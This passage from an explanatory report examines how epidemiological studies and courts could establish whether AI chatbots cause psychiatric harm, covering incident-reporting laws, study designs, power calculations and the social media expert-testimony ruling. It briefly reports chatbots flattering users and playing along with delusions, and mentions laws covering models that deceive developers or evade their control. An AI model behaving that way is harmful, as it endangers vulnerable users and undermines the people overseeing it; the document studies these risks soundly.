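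The bigger problem for a court is that the study counts replies, not injuries. Some people in the 4 million conversations may have gone on to harm themselves, and some of them may have done so because of the reply, but the study estimates neither number. It also compares chatbots in 2025 with chatbots in 2024, so it cannot show what would have happened without chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a full analysis would subtract any harm the chatbots prevented.

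### A million users a week is not an excess

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, applies this rate to more than 800 million weekly users and gets over a million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

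The number is also only a rough count of people in distress. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss too many real cases. When a condition is rare, even a low error rate can make many of the flags false. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 users are planning suicide. A detector that finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else will raise about 60 false alarms. The company would then report about 150 users, or 0.15%, and 40% of them would have been flagged wrongly. The rate of bad replies is uncertain too, because OpenAI's own clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time when they judged whether the chatbot's replies were acceptable.

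But the main problem, as with OpenAI's psychosis figure, is that there is no comparison group. If 0.12% of comparable people who don't use ChatGPT showed the same signs in a week, the relative risk would be 0.15 ÷ 0.12 = 1.25, and the excess fraction would be 20%. If the figure for non-users were 0.15%, there would be no excess, and if it were 0.20%, users would show the signs less often than non-users. All three are compatible with what OpenAI published, and a controlled study is needed to find the right one.

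The figure is more useful as a measure of exposure, which is how Mengesha and colleagues used it. Over a million people a week may be having conversations in which a bad reply could do serious damage. That is a good reason to test replies carefully, and it would help a claimant argue that the danger was foreseeable.

### What developers have to report

Better data could come from AI companies. One relevant duty is in Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to monitor them after release. This legal category covers certain uses in areas such as employment, education and essential services. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of this monitoring, which is collecting and reviewing experience from use to find problems that need correcting.

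Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of learning of the incident (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law.

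Sources disagree about whether these duties apply yet. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for both articles. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the start date for incident reporting as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

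The confusion arises from the 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, which postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk to those two later dates but did not postpone Articles 72 and 73. The two articles therefore seem to have applied since August 2026 but covered no systems, which makes the bank's dates more realistic. Most high-risk systems already on the market by then will stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly.

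Even after 2027, these reports may miss the kind of harm in the invented example. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts hospitalisation and serious psychological disease as serious harm, and it accepts indirect causes, such as software that misreads a scan and misleads a doctor. But it treats an AI failure as causal only if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This is close to the test that all 260 claimants failed. If the invented chatbot were a high-risk system, its provider could find a 23% probability of causation for each admission and report none. The Act's phrase "reasonable likelihood" could support a lower threshold, and for deaths a suspicion is enough, so a cautious provider might report more.

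The draft's examples of reportable incidents include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, which someone could discover by comparing groups of applicants. The draft gives no similar example for health, where a rise in hospital admissions might be the only evidence.

A general-purpose chatbot may not count as a high-risk system. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the various reports go to different authorities and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. Without a combined collection, an outside researcher could not even calculate a PRR.

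California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model, certain kinds of deception of the developer by a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk".

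A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The 60 admissions that the invented chatbot caused in a year would not qualify, and neither would 6,000, because each was a separate event and playing along with a delusion is not on the list. Depression among heavy users, or crashes by drivers who have become slightly less attentive, would go unreported for the same reasons.

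The incident reports that California receives are exempt from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, but these summaries are unlikely to help anyone trace a particular injury. A claimant will usually need a court order to see a maker's own complaint records.

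## Measuring the excess with population studies

A population study, unlike a collection of complaints, also counts the users who were fine and the people who never used the product. For the hypothetical chatbot, researchers would follow a million users and a million non-users for a year and find 260 admissions among users and 200 among non-users, a relative risk of 1.3.

Admission counts would vary slightly from year to year by chance, even if the chatbot stayed the same. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time if chance is the only source of error. Here the interval runs from about 1.08 to 1.56, so the excess fraction could be from 8% to 36%. If an interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect, and researchers call the result not statistically significant.

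The interval doesn't allow for the possibility that users and non-users were different to begin with. With chatbots, they probably are.

### The distressed user who seeks out a chatbot

Suppose for a moment that the chatbot is harmless. One person in ten is in severe distress, and distressed people have 1,100 admissions per million a year, against 100 for everyone else. Together that makes 200 per million. But distressed people are drawn to the chatbot, so they make up 16% of its users:

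16% × 1,100 + 84% × 100 = 260

The relative risk is again 1.3, although the chatbot has caused no admissions. Epidemiologists call this confounding. A third factor, in this case distress, makes people more likely both to use the chatbot and to go to hospital. Green and colleagues call such differences between groups the "Achilles' heel" of observational studies, in which researchers do not decide who is exposed.

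In reverse causation, the illness leads to the exposure. Someone in the first weeks of a psychotic episode may sleep badly, spend the nights typing to a chatbot and go to hospital a month later. The illness had already begun when the conversations took place, even though they preceded the admission.

There is good evidence that distressed people seek out chatbots. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe distress. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of US adults, people with moderate to severe symptoms had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health support (interval 1.36 to 2.15). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

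Researchers usually correct for this by comparing users with similar non-users. In the harmless example, distressed users and distressed non-users both have 1,100 admissions per million, so the difference disappears when researchers analyze distressed people separately. But researchers need to have measured distress before people started using the chatbot, because if the chatbot itself causes distress, adjusting for distress measured later would hide part of the harm.

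A large survey shows how hard this is in practice. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, questioned 20,847 people in spring 2025. Daily AI users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression (1.15 to 1.46). About a quarter of the other participants were also that depressed, so the relative risk was only about 1.2. Adjusting for social media use did not change the result. But the researchers had no psychiatric histories and asked about AI use and mood at the same time. They acknowledge that the results fit depression leading to AI use just as well as the reverse.

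Daily users scored about one point higher on a 27-point depression scale, but people who used AI several times a day scored no worse than people who used it once a day. If AI were causing the depression, we might expect heavier users to score worse. What people use AI for may matter more than how often they use it. In *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese students, overall frequency of use was not linked to depressive symptoms. Using AI for companionship was associated with slightly more symptoms, and using it to search for information was associated with fewer.

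### Following users over time

A cohort study starts with people who are well, records which of them use the chatbot, and follows everyone to see who falls ill. This makes it suitable for harms that build up slowly, such as depression. Its main weakness is that people choose whether to use the chatbot, so users and non-users may differ in ways nobody recorded.

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, analysed three waves of a national survey as though they came from a randomised trial. They treated people who used AI several times a week or more as the treatment group and used statistical weighting to approximate a fair comparison. At follow-up, the frequent users' depression scores had changed by 0.18 points less than other people's, with an interval from 0.94 less to 0.59 more, which makes an average effect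 of one point unlikely. The researchers now suspect that confounding produced the link in earlier surveys, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression*.

This is the best evidence so far against a large average effect, but only 3,109 of the 19,099 participants came back for the follow-up. People in hospital are probably among the least likely to answer a survey. The average could also miss the sort of harm in the invented example. If a chatbot raised the scores of 60 users in a million by 20 points each and did not affect anyone else, the average would rise by 0.0012 points. The researchers say they cannot rule out substantial effects in a very small group.

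Heavy users of companion apps may be such a group. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being. It had a small indirect link to lower well-being, of two or three hundredths of a standard deviation, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who used the app heavily at the second survey had lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people. But the researchers measured later use, time with people and later well-being at the same time, so loneliness could have led people to use the app more. Everyone surveyed already used the app at the start, so there were also no non-users to compare them with.

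Cohort studies usually rely on people's own reports of their use, which are often wrong. If a quarter of the supposed non-users in the invented study had used the chatbot, their group's rate would be 215 per million instead of 200, and the relative risk would fall from 1.3 to 1.21.

### Starting from the patients

A case-control study starts with people who were harmed and looks back at whether they were exposed to the suspected cause. Suppose the invented chatbot's million users live in a country of four million people. The three million non-users have 600 admissions at the background rate, which, with the users' 260, makes 860 patients. The researchers pick 860 other people at random and ask both groups whether they used the chatbot.

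| | Used the chatbot | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 260 | 600 |
| Comparison group | 215 | 645 |

Odds ratio = (260 ÷ 600) ÷ (215 ÷ 645) = 1.3

For a rare harm, the odds ratio is almost the same as the relative risk. The interval, 1.05 to 1.61, is nearly as narrow as in the cohort study of two million people, but the researchers had to ask only 1,720 people about their chatbot use. This makes the design attractive for rare events such as psychiatric admissions and suicides.

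The main weakness of comparing patients with healthy people is that it is hard to find out who used the chatbot. The family of a patient who has just had a breakdown may search his phone for an explanation, whereas nobody searches the phones of healthy people. This difference alone could create an apparent excess.

Two hospital studies have done the first half of this work by finding patients. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes a Danish team that searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The team found these terms in the notes of 126 patients. Chatbot use may have harmed 38 of them, including 11 whose delusions got worse, while 32 had used chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their symptoms or for company.

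The second study covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 28 of them (0.013%) had psychosis linked to chatbot use. The chatbot mostly worsened existing symptoms (64%) and rarely set off new ones. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the researchers' summary, adds that another 17 patients with psychosis had neutral interactions with AI, and 28 had delusions about AI with no record of using it.

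These studies make it more plausible that chatbots can worsen psychosis, but neither can give a relative risk. The 28 cases are almost certainly an undercount, because doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots. Some of those patients might have become just as ill without using a chatbot. The Danish researchers accept that both problems apply to their 38 patients. A case-control study would need to ask every patient, and comparable people who stayed well, the same questions about chatbots.

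### Comparing people with themselves

In a self-controlled study, each patient serves as his or her own comparison. Suppose that each user of the invented chatbot has 13 weeks of heavy use in the year and 39 weeks of light use, and that heavy use causes all 60 excess admissions. Of the 200 background admissions, 50 would fall in heavy weeks by chance, which makes 110 admissions in heavy weeks and 150 in the rest:

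Rate ratio = (110 ÷ 13) ÷ (150 ÷ 39) = 2.2

The design removes confounding by anything that stays the same during the year, such as genes, childhood or a family history of psychosis. It could work well for chatbots because their logs show exactly when people used them. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan by UCSF and Stanford researchers to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could supply the dates of chatbot use and treatment.

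Reverse causation is the main weakness. If people who are becoming psychotic chat more in the weeks before they reach hospital, the ratio will be high even if the chatbot is harmless. Researchers can partly check for this by looking at whether symptoms or sleeplessness began before the heavy use.

### When the model changes

Users don't choose when a company replaces its model, so a sudden change in harm at that date is harder to attribute to who was using the chatbot. Parikh and colleagues suggest using changes in safety filters or regulation as natural experiments in the same way.

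In the earlier example of a model replaced on 1 July, admissions rose from 110 before the change to 150 after it, a ratio of 1.36 with an interval of 1.07 to 1.74. The main weakness of this comparison is that other things change too. If admissions among non-users also rose by 20% between the two halves, only a 14% rise would be left to attribute to the new model. The study therefore needs a comparison group that did not get the update.

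Of the 28 cases in the Vanderbilt study, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connect this with the model's tendency to flatter and agree with users. But more than half of the study period came after the release, so about 16 of the 28 cases would have fallen there even if cases had occurred at a steady rate. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of users in the United States also grew about sevenfold over 2024 and 2025, which could explain the pattern without any change in risk per user.

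In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied 19 occasions when companies changed or withdrew an AI companion. They used software to classify posts in the apps' Reddit forums and compared them with posts in unrelated forums to check for wider trends. At the time of a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, with an uncertainty interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

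Forum posts are a poor proxy for hospital admissions, and angry users may simply have posted more. The study also included most kinds of change only if users had reacted badly, which made it more likely to find distress. But it does suggest that if a company withdraws a harmful model and admissions rise for a month, the loss of the companion may be the cause, and the rise would not necessarily mean that the old model was safer.

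### Trials and holdout groups

Random assignment deals with both confounding and reverse causation because chance decides who gets the chatbot, so distressed people end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. Green and colleagues call this the gold standard but note that researchers cannot knowingly expose people to something they suspect is harmful. Researchers can still test products they expect to help, or ask people to stop using something.

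A developer can also use a holdout group, a random sample of users who keep the old version while everyone else gets the new one. Companies already experiment on users in similar ways. Do and colleagues mention that the companion app Chai experimentally limited users' visible chat history to the last 14 days. A developer that already plans to introduce a safeguard could release it to a random half of users first and compare outcomes for a few months. Withholding it from the other half would be harder to defend if the developer already had strong evidence that the safeguard saved lives.

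The largest trial described here, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings so that some versions were warm and relationship-seeking and others were cold and formal. The warmer versions made people more attached but had no measurable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, from −0.05 to 0.05). People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06, from −0.11 to −0.01).

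Everyone in that trial used AI, so it shows the effect of one kind of AI conversation compared with another. A second group of 1,506 people used the model only once, but the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random. OpenAI's trial with MIT, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), measured loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, but *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that it also had no group that went without a chatbot. A trial can include such a group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks with the companion app Replika or with an activity that did not involve AI.

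Trials of apps designed to improve mental health have mostly found modest benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), positive feelings after six weeks were a third of a standard deviation higher in people who received a well-being app than in a control group, but negative feelings were no lower. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies and finds short-term falls in depressive symptoms and mixed results for anxiety. These results may not apply to a general chatbot not designed as therapy. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, set up a direct comparison between a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and no chatbot, but with only 185 people.

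### Why small studies that find nothing prove little

A study's power is the chance that it will find a statistically significant difference if there really is one of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. For a rare harm, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

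The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power, while p₁ and p₂ are the two risks. For a rise from 200 to 260 per million:

n = 7.84 × 0.00046 ÷ 0.00006² ≈ 1,000,000

So the study needs about a million people in each group for a year. The number depends heavily on the comparison:

| 260 admissions per million compared with | Expected per million | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
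| The nurses' phone line | 120 | 150,000 |
| No chatbot | 200 | 1 million |
| The same version with a safeguard | 220 | 2.4 million |
| The previous version | 250 | 40 million |

A claimant who blames a rushed update may need a study forty times as large as a claimant who blames the whole chatbot would need.

With 100,000 people in each group, researchers would expect 26 admissions among users and 20 among non-users. The confidence interval for the relative risk would run from 0.73 to 2.33, and the power would be about 14%. About six in seven studies of this size would therefore find no significant effect, even though the chatbot puts 60 people a year in hospital. The seventh would overstate the effect, because with 20 admissions among non-users, a result is significant only if there are about 35 among users, a relative risk of 1.75 rather than the expected 1.3.

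Kirk and colleagues' trial was large for its field, but at the invented chatbot's rate, we would expect about 0.04 admissions among its 2,028 participants in four weeks, or one admission per 25 such trials. Its null result is therefore good evidence about average mood over a month, but almost none about psychiatric crises.

### What the antidepressant trials could detect

Drug regulators have sometimes solved this problem by combining trials and counting a more common harm. In 2004, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put a warning on antidepressants after pooling 24 short trials in children and teenagers. No patients in the trials died by suicide, but about 4% of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, against 2% of those on a placebo.

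*Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs* (Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin, 2006) presents the FDA's full analysis of 4,582 patients. The pooled relative risk was 1.95, with a confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.98, which gives an excess fraction of about 49%, with a range of 22% to 66%. Only one of the trials reached statistical significance on its own, and four had no suicidal events, so someone who read them one at a time could easily have concluded that there was no problem.

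The FDA could do this with a few thousand patients because the outcome was common. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes only about 1,100 people in each group. Chatbot researchers could copy the approach by recording suicidal thoughts the same way in every trial and pooling the results. But the antidepressant trials could not show whether the drugs changed the number of suicides, and pooled chatbot trials would have the same limitation.

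### The data that developers hold

Developers have enough users to study a million people in each group, which would be an enormous number for a university. Two million people would be a quarter of 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025. A developer also knows when each person used the chatbot and which model answered, and it can randomly choose who gets an update first. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's paper on its trial with MIT, shows that a developer can do such research properly. The two organisations obtained approval from an ethics board, published their questions in advance and asked participants for consent.

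However, developers usually can't see who goes to hospital. Hospitals, insurers and national health registers hold those records, so someone has to link them to developers' logs while protecting users' privacy. The logs also leave out people who don't use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on the logs to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

Mandatory reporting gives outside researchers some independent access to data on drugs. AI companies mostly decide what to share, and Parikh and colleagues want laws that require them to share data with researchers under privacy safeguards. A linked study could help developers as well as claimants. If a million users and a million comparable non-users each had 200 admissions, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk would be 0.82 to 1.22, which would put the upper limit on the excess fraction at about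 18%.

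## Proving in court that the system can cause the harm

An expert witness reads the epidemiology papers, which jurors rarely do, and gives an opinion on general causation, meaning whether the invented chatbot can cause psychiatric crises at all. But a judge first decides whether the jury may hear that opinion. When thousands of people sue over the same product, this decision can matter more than any single trial, because claimants without admissible expert testimony will usually all lose.

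### How judges screen experts

Federal judges in the United States apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence to expert testimony. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case.

Much of the law on this question comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to check whether an expert's method is reliable. It suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong and whether the field accepts it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. A 2023 amendment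 to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 clarified that the party offering the expert must prove reliability to the judge, because some judges had been leaving that question to the jury.

California's state courts use the *Sargon* test, named after a 2012 case, to decide whether to admit expert testimony. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) likens it to *Daubert*. The judge excludes an opinion if the expert relied on material that no expert could reasonably rely on, if the material doesn't support the expert's reasons, or if the opinion is speculative. The judge may not choose between competing experts or reject an opinion because its conclusion seems wrong.

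### Nine questions about a possible cause

Epidemiology can show that an exposure is associated with a harm, but someone still has to judge whether the exposure causes the harm. Experts often make that judgment using nine considerations that Bradford Hill published in 1965.

Suppose an expert on the invented chatbot has a cohort study and a case-control study that both give a relative risk of 1.3. The expert also has a self-controlled study and figures showing a rise in admissions after a model update.

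| Consideration | In plain words | The invented chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the relative risk? | Only 1.3, so confounding could explain it |
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Yes, but they may share the same confounding |
| Specificity | Does the harm have few other causes? | No, it has many |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Usually, but some patients may already have been falling ill |
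| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Yes, admissions are 2.2 times as frequent in weeks of heavy use |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes, the chatbot plays along with delusions |
| Coherence | Does it fit what else we know? | Hard to say, because in a country of four million people admissions would rise only from 800 to 860 |
| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the harm? | Perhaps, since admissions rose after the update, but nobody has run a trial |
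| Analogy | Does anything similar do similar harm? | Yes, a close companion can draw someone into a shared delusion |

The evidence does not have to satisfy a set number of Hill's nine viewpoints. Hill warned that none of them could settle the question of causation, although a cause has to come before its effect. Two careful experts could look at this table and disagree, and under *Sargon* both could probably testify.

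### Three earlier cases

The closest completed test of this kind of evidence comes from lawsuits over social media. Young users and their parents sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, claiming that the platforms' design had damaged the users' mental health. The companies asked the judge to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users’ Authority to Testify on Distress*, the companies' lawyers indicated that excluding the experts could end the cases of hundreds of plaintiffs.

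On 22 September 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) admitted ten of the eleven. She drew heavily on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a California appeal about a railway worker who died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after years of exposure to diesel exhaust. One expert had calculated that such exposure would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people. The trial judge in *Garner* excluded his opinion, along with those of two other experts, because the figure covered all cancers and no study had specifically linked diesel exhaust to non-Hodgkin's lymphoma.

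The appeal court reversed that decision. It held that an expert does not need a published study that reaches exactly the same conclusion, because some questions are too new or too narrow for anyone to have published on them. It also held that an expert may disagree with a scientific agency. The court accepted that an expert's opinion will go somewhat beyond the data when the evidence is limited, and it allowed the expert to rely on reasoned judgment to reach that opinion.

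The companies preferred *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), in which patients claimed that two diabetes drugs caused heart failure. Their expert relied on one randomised trial, in which patients on the drugs' shared active ingredient were hospitalised for heart failure more often. The trial's researchers had warned that this might be a false alarm because they had tested many outcomes. A trial that tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The expert admitted that the result could be due to chance. He also left out observational studies that had found no link, and used animal studies that he conceded he was not qualified to analyse. The trial judge faulted his handling of six of the nine Bradford Hill considerations and excluded him, and the appeal court agreed.

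The *Onglyza* expert had better data than the *Garner* expert, because he had a randomised trial of the drug in dispute. He lost because he relied on that trial and ignored the studies that found no harm. An expert on chatbots who did the same with one alarming study would run the same risk.

The companies also cited a 2023 federal ruling on the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). Families claimed that taking it in pregnancy had caused autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in their children. Their experts had analysed these conditions together with other developmental disorders. The judge found that this "transdiagnostic" approach obscured the question of causation, and rejected the experts' evidence partly for that reason.

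### Ten experts in, one out

Most of the experts in the social media cases had reviewed the published research, and some had added their own studies or the companies' internal documents. These five show the range:

| Expert | What the opinion rested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Goldfield | A review of five years of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and the Bradford Hill considerations | Admitted, except on what the companies knew |
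| Jean Twenge, psychologist | Trends over time, surveys, studies that followed teenagers, and experiments in which people cut their use | Admitted |
| Eva Telzer, neuroscientist | Brain imaging and studies of teenagers over several years | Admitted |
| Arturo Bejar, former Meta engineer | Company data and his own tests of safety features | Admitted on excessive use, but not on mental illness |
| Lotte Rubaek, clinical psychologist | Years of treating young people who harm themselves | Excluded |

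Kuhl accepted that Rubaek knew how to diagnose and treat patients. But Rubaek had not reviewed the research thoroughly, and the plaintiffs could not identify a reliable method she had used to link features such as notifications to self-harm. Explaining why one patient is ill takes different expertise from showing how a product affects young people in general.

This part of the ruling matters a great deal for claims about chatbots, because much of the evidence on psychosis so far consists of cases that clinicians have noticed, such as those at Vanderbilt and in Denmark. Under the Kuhl ruling, a psychiatrist who had treated a dozen such patients but had done no wider review probably could not testify as an expert on general causation. The psychiatrist could still be a very useful witness about one of those patients.

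### Content and design

The companies argued that the experts had not separated the effects of a platform's design from the effects of what other people post there. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for other people's content, so the plaintiffs could sue over endless scrolling but not over a particular video about dieting. When the companies' lawyers asked Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist, for a study that showed people the same posts while varying the platform's features, she could not name one.

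Kuhl replied that a harm can have more than one cause. If a teenager would have stayed well without the videos, and would also have stayed well without the endless scrolling that kept her watching them, both caused her illness. The experts therefore needed a reliable basis for saying that design can also cause harm, but did not have to show that content was harmless.

She also reasoned that many of the studies had found harm regardless of what participants watched, which suggested that the design was responsible. This argument is weaker, because a study can appear to show that even when the content is responsible. If dieting videos harmed the teenagers who watched them and nothing else on the platform harmed anyone, a study that measured only hours of use would still find more illness among heavy users, because they see more dieting videos. Experiments that switch off one feature and leave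 the content unchanged would be much better evidence.

A chatbot's maker cannot blame other people's posts as easily as a social media company can, because the chatbot writes its own replies. But if a claimant blames one feature, such as the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, it is again hard to separate that feature's effect from the effects of everything else. Most research on chatbots cannot do this, because it measures how often people use them.

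### Grouping harms and products

The companies also objected that the experts had grouped different illnesses and different platforms together. Kuhl distinguished the acetaminophen case, where the families sued over two specific disorders. The social media plaintiffs alleged a wide range of mental and emotional harm, and the companies had not shown that psychiatrists always study each condition separately. Twenge testified that the harms she studied are highly correlated.

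Grouping can still mislead, as the invented example shows if we divide its admissions by diagnosis:

| | Expected | Observed | Relative risk | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 40 | 90 | 2.25 | 56% |
| Everything else | 160 | 170 | 1.06 | 6% |
| All admissions | 200 | 260 | 1.30 | 23% |

An expert who reported only the bottom row would understate the evidence for a patient with psychosis and overstate it for a patient with depression. If the 10 extra admissions in the middle row were due to chance, the chatbot might not cause depression, and the depressed patient would be relying on evidence that it causes psychosis. Kuhl left such points to cross-examination, which is reasonable only if the companies' lawyers can get the figures for each condition.

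The pediatrician Dimitri Christakis compared social media platforms to cigarettes. Health officials warn about smoking in general, not about each brand, because all brands do harm in the same way. Kuhl accepted that the platforms might be similar enough to study together, because the plaintiffs alleged shared features such as endless scrolling and the companies offered little evidence to the contrary.

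The comparison works less well for chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that one company's models replied badly far less often at the end of 2025 than at the start, and the difference between companies could be even larger. A study of "AI use" that combined such models might provide very little evidence about the model a particular claimant used.

### Selective or limited studies

Much of the companies' remaining criticism concerned the studies. Many were cross-sectional, so researchers measured social media use and mood at the same time and could not tell which came first. Christakis had cited a survey of high-school students in which frequent social media users had a 35% higher risk of persistent sadness and a 21% higher risk of seriously considering suicide. He conceded in his report that sad teenagers might use social media more, or that sadness and social media use might each increase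 the other.

Kuhl held that this weakness did not justify excluding him, though the companies could raise it in cross-examination. She also accepted Bagot's point that some ideal studies are impossible because people know whether they are using social media. The experts had not relied on cross-sectional surveys alone. She cited earlier rulings that allow an expert to draw a conclusion from many imperfect studies taken together.

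The companies also accused the experts of choosing convenient studies. Twenge, for example, had discussed a well-known 2019 paper that found a correlation of only −0.056 between social media use and well-being, which means that social media use accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in well-being. The paper argued that this was too small to matter, whereas Twenge pointed out that the correlation went in the same direction as in other studies. Kuhl left the disagreement to the jury. A tiny average correlation can hide serious harm to a few people, but it can equally result from slight confounding.

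The companies damaged their own case with several errors. For example, they cited a YouTube video of Telzer for a statement about the limits of the research, but the plaintiffs showed that she had not said it in the video. Kuhl wrote that such errors did not inspire confidence.

The companies also objected that "social media addiction" does not appear in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the standard American handbook of psychiatric diagnoses. Kuhl held that the omission was not enough to exclude an expert who believes the condition exists. Chatbot makers would probably raise the same objection to "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis either.

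### Whether such rulings let in weak science

To the defence, rulings like this let a jury treat an open scientific question as settled. Some research supported the companies. In 2024, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Telzer had co-written a 2025 paper that described the link between social media and well-being as inconclusive. Jurors aren't trained to spot confounding, and they may trust a confident professor more than a lawyer's questions. Admitting the experts also puts pressure on a company to settle thousands of claims, even if the experts are wrong.

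The best reply, from *Garner*, is that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose their day in court merely because researchers have not finished studying it. Good studies can take a decade, and by then the deadline to sue will have passed for many of the injured. If courts required a complete body of research, a company would be safest from liability while nobody had studied its product, so it would have a reason to keep its data from researchers.

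This reply is convincing when the right study does not exist, but much less so when someone has done the study and found no effect. Both situations arise with chatbots. Perlis and colleagues' emulated trial found no sign that frequent AI use worsened depression on average, so an expert who claimed a large average effect would have to explain that result. But nobody has published a study of chatbot use and psychiatric admissions that is large enough to detect a relative risk of 1.3. An expert who inferred such a risk from smaller studies and a plausible mechanism would be in much the same position as the expert in *Garner*.

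A federal judge might have been stricter. Kuhl wrote repeatedly that the companies had failed to show that a method was unreliable, whereas Rule 702 would have required the plaintiffs to show that it was reliable. The same expert on chatbots could therefore be allowed to testify in a Los Angeles state court but not in a federal court in the same city.

### From "can cause" to "did cause"

Kuhl made clear that her ruling was narrow. An expert on general causation does not have to link the product to any one plaintiff. A different expert, who knows how that plaintiff used the product and what else was going on in his or her life, must address that link, and the jury finally decides it.

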